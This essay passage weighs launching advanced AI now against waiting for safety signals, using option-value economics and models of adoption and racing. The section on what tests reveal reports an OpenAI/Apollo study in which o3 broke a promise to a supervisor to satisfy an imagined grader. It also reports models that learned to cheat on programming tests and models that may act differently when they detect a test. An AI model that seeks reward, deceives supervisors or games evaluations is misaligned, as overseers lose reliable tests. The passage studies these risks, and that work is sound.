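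E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]),

where *D* and *P* are the later benefits of developed and preserved land, and E is the average over everything they might learn. The result is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book on investment. Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today brings an average profit of $600, so an ordinary appraisal favours building it. But a firm that waits a year can see the new price first and build only if it is $300. It then makes $1,700 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth about $773 today, so the firm should wait.

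Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that the two measures of option value differ, although Fisher treats them as equivalent. Arrow and Fisher measure the value of learning to someone who has preserved the land, while Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of preserving it minus what the owner gave up. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, offers a rule for timing, under which an investor goes ahead only when delaying the project would cost more than the expected gain from waiting for information.

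### Launching now or waiting for a signal

Suppose a superhuman machine is ready. Launching it will be worth +100 or −100 with equal chance, and nobody can undo the launch. Launching now is therefore worth 0 on average. Waiting costs 5 and brings a signal, such as the result of a safety test, that is right with probability *r* whichever kind of machine it is. If people then launch only on a good signal, waiting is worth

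100 × *r*/2 − 100 × (1 − *r*)/2 − 5 = 50(2*r* − 1) − 5.

Waiting is better when *r* is above 0.55, so the test has to be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. If the test is right 80% of the time, the information is worth 30 and waiting has a net value of 25.

This depends on three conditions. First, launching has to be harder to undo than waiting. If people could switch off a bad machine after losing only 10, launching now would be worth 45, and they would do better to try it. Second, waiting has to teach them something. The OECD's account of option value includes this condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If *r* is 0.5, waiting loses them 5 and teaches them nothing. Third, they must still be able to decide whether to launch after they have learned.

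The speed argument starts from ignorance, which the example represents as even odds. Here is what happens as people become more confident that the machine is good.

| Chance that the machine is good | Launch now | Wait for a signal that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25 |
| 60% | 20 | 35 |
| 70% | 40 | 45 |
| 75% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 80 | 75 |

Someone who is 90% confident would launch even after a bad signal, so the test only wastes 5. More generally, anyone who would otherwise launch should wait only if the signal's accuracy exceeds their confidence by more than five percentage points. The less confident they are, the stronger their reason to run the test. This is awkward for the speed argument, because its premise is that the future is unknowable, and information is worth most to people who are roughly that uncertain.

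### Do people have to build it to learn about it?

A supporter of speed can reply that people know just as little about *r*, and that it may be no better than 0.5 until someone builds and uses the machine. Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about this.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it by then won't be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.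 So it is best to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add the others gradually. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points.

If the technology raises growth by 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should be adopted more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it. Bostrom's argument about the stars has the same structure. The result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

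In this model, people learn at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only by using the technology, and discover it sooner the more widely they use it.

His model has two periods. Suppose that using the technology everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, that there is a 27% chance of a hidden harm of 4 per period, and that a laboratory would detect the harm 80% of the time. Without discounting, the best plans are as follows.

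| How people learn | If they can stop using the technology | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Use it everywhere at once: worth 0.65 | Use it in about 45% of the economy: worth 0.08 |
| In a laboratory | Wait: worth 0.57 | Wait: worth 0.57 |

Using the technology everywhere for one period loses 0.08 on average. If people can learn whether it is safe only by using it, and can stop afterwards, the loss is worth accepting because there is a 73% chance that they can then enjoy the benefit safely. If they can't stop, they will have to live with any harm they find, so they should risk a partial trial at most. With a good laboratory, they have no reason to accept a loss to find out.

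Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they concede that early use might speed up learning or increase the danger. Their assumption seems right for some harms, but learning about others seems to depend on use. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but they can't easily find out there what ten years of chatbots will do to schools.

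Gans mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he notes that fears of catastrophe are mostly about systems more advanced than today's. Like Barnett's argument from cars and lifts, his case for acceleration covers only harms that people survive. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

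Building a machine and launching it can also be separate steps, which is why Bostrom could advise building quickly and then pausing. But that works only if the laboratory can contain the system, because otherwise building it also launches it and the signal arrives too late.

### What can a test reveal in advance?

Some recent evidence suggests that developers can study at least one dangerous disposition before they release a model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model expects to be rewarded. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour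 looks the same either way.

To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other set reversed their preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming job it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

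They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The results were similar in a test where the model could falsify reports and, on average, across 14 tests of harmless programming style.

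Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research, a separate organisation. On one question of style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

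This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn by waiting, because the researchers measured a disposition that ordinary behaviour can hide and watched it grow during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, recommends looking for it during training as well as after release. But the evidence for growth comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The method also took a lot of tuning, so finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model lacks the disposition or that the test failed. Future models might also notice that someone had altered their beliefs, and hide how they would otherwise have behaved.

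That possibility matters because a test is useful only if bad machines fail it more often than good ones. Let *h* be the chance that a good machine passes and *f* the chance that a bad one does. If a machine is equally likely to be good or bad, waiting for the test is worth 50(*h* − *f*) − 5. When *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2, waiting is worth 25, as before. If bad machines learn to pass as often as good ones, waiting is worth −5.

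A useless test that people trust can do more damage than that. Suppose only 30% of machines are good. Launching one blindly is then worth −40 on average, so people who know this wouldn't launch. If 80% of good machines and 80% of bad ones pass the test, and people launch every machine that passes, they lose 37 on average.

Reward-seeking makes this problem more likely, since a model that behaves well whenever it predicts that a grader will reward good behaviour may do very well on safety tests. When Højmark and colleagues told models directly what the grader preferred, some responded as if the statement were a trap, so the researchers used the invented documents instead. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own audits, in which researchers search for situations that make a model misbehave. A model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the situations researchers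 construct may never arise in ordinary use.

None of this gives us a value of *r* for a superhuman machine, but it makes it hard to claim that people can learn nothing in advance. It also identifies a good use for a delay, which is to develop tests that a dangerous machine can't easily pass.

### Who decides after the wait?

The launch example has assumed that nobody else acts in the meantime. Suppose instead that a rival launches blindly during the wait with probability *k*. A blind launch is worth 0 on average, so waiting for a signal that is right 80% of the time is worth

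30(1 − *k*) − 5.

The value of waiting falls to zero when *k* is five-sixths. So if a rival's launch would be no worse than ours, waiting is worthwhile unless the rival is very likely to launch. If a rival's blind launch would be worth −20, perhaps because the rival is more careless or would abuse its power, the limit falls to one half. Cowen's worry about a transition led by China would enter the calculation here.

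Ordinary commercial incentives can also lead a rival to launch blind. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models the race to advanced AI and calculates how much of the damage from a disaster developers must bear before waiting becomes worthwhile for them. In the launch example, suppose a company keeps the whole 100 from a success but loses only *L* in a disaster. Launching now is worth 50 − 0.5*L* to the company, and waiting for the signal is worth 35 − 0.1*L*. It prefers to wait only if *L* is above 37.5, although waiting is better for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that firms adopt AI in general too fast when they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

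People could also get a bad signal and launch anyway. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar problem with the argument that humanity should avoid extinction because its descendants can always decide to stop if the future turns out badly. In the worst futures, whoever was in charge would probably have neither the power nor the wish to stop.

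A safety test is valuable only if someone able to stop the launch is willing to do so. If the people in charge would ignore a bad signal five times out of six, waiting is again worth nothing. The same is true if a temporary delay has a five-in-six chance of becoming a permanent ban, because never launching is also worth 0. Supporters of speed are right that delay can close options, but in this example it has to be quite likely to do so before launching immediately is better.

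The losses from waiting add up, and people usually learn the easiest things first. Suppose each year of waiting loses 5, counting both lives lost and background risk, and the signal would be right 70% of the time after one year, 80% after two, 85% after three and 87.5% after four. Waiting is then worth 15, 20, 20 and 17.5. By Bernanke's rule, people should decide after two or three years, when the gain from another year of learning no longer exceeds the loss. Option value can therefore justify a delay with a purpose, but not one that lasts until every doubt has gone.

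### Should anyone stake everything on a good bet?

In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom started from moral ignorance, as Yudkowsky had in 1998, but reached almost the opposite conclusion. If people are deeply unsure what is worth aiming for, he argued, they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. That means preventing existential catastrophes, which would end the search. But Bostrom also counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so he wasn't recommending that people wait indefinitely.

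Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes his rule that people who care equally about every generation should concentrate entirely on reducing existential risk. The rule would make sense if the likely futures were sharply divided in value, but people may also be able to make a surviving civilisation much better or worse. The launch example has the same limitation, because its machine is either wonderful or terrible. It leaves out a launch that everyone survives but that also closes options, by fixing a mediocre arrangement in place for a very long time.

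Scott Alexander argued in a 2023 essay that people shouldn't stake everything even on a favourable bet. He accepted that too much caution about nuclear power and housing had done great harm, and he thought technology in general was an excellent bet. But in his view, a technology that could destroy the world puts everything at stake.

Suppose you have $1,000 and can bet repeatedly on a coin flip that you win 60% of the time. A win doubles your stake, and a loss takes it. If you bet everything ten times, you end up with either $1,024,000 or nothing. The average is about $6,200, but you have a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet, you stake a fifth of your money each time. Your average after ten bets is lower, at $1,480, but with six wins and four losses you have about $1,220 and can keep playing.

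This doesn't refute expected value. If your millionth dollar were worth as much to you as your first, you should bet everything whenever the odds favour you. The Kelly criterion fits people who value each doubling of their money equally. That is closer to how most of us feel about money, but it isn't obvious that we should feel the same way about the future of humanity.

Alexander's point still holds where people can reduce the stakes by trying limited systems before more powerful ones and stopping if something goes wrong, much as Gans recommends. But when the only choice left is the date of a launch that could kill everyone, waiting doesn't reduce the stakes and helps only by improving the odds.

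Refusing to launch is also a bet, because of the background risk, but a much smaller one. By the estimates discussed earlier, that risk is around 1% over ten years, while launching the machine in our example has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Waiting for a signal that is right 80% of the time, and launching only if it is favourable, cuts that chance to 10%. It also brings a 10% chance of rejecting a good machine, but people can test that machine again.
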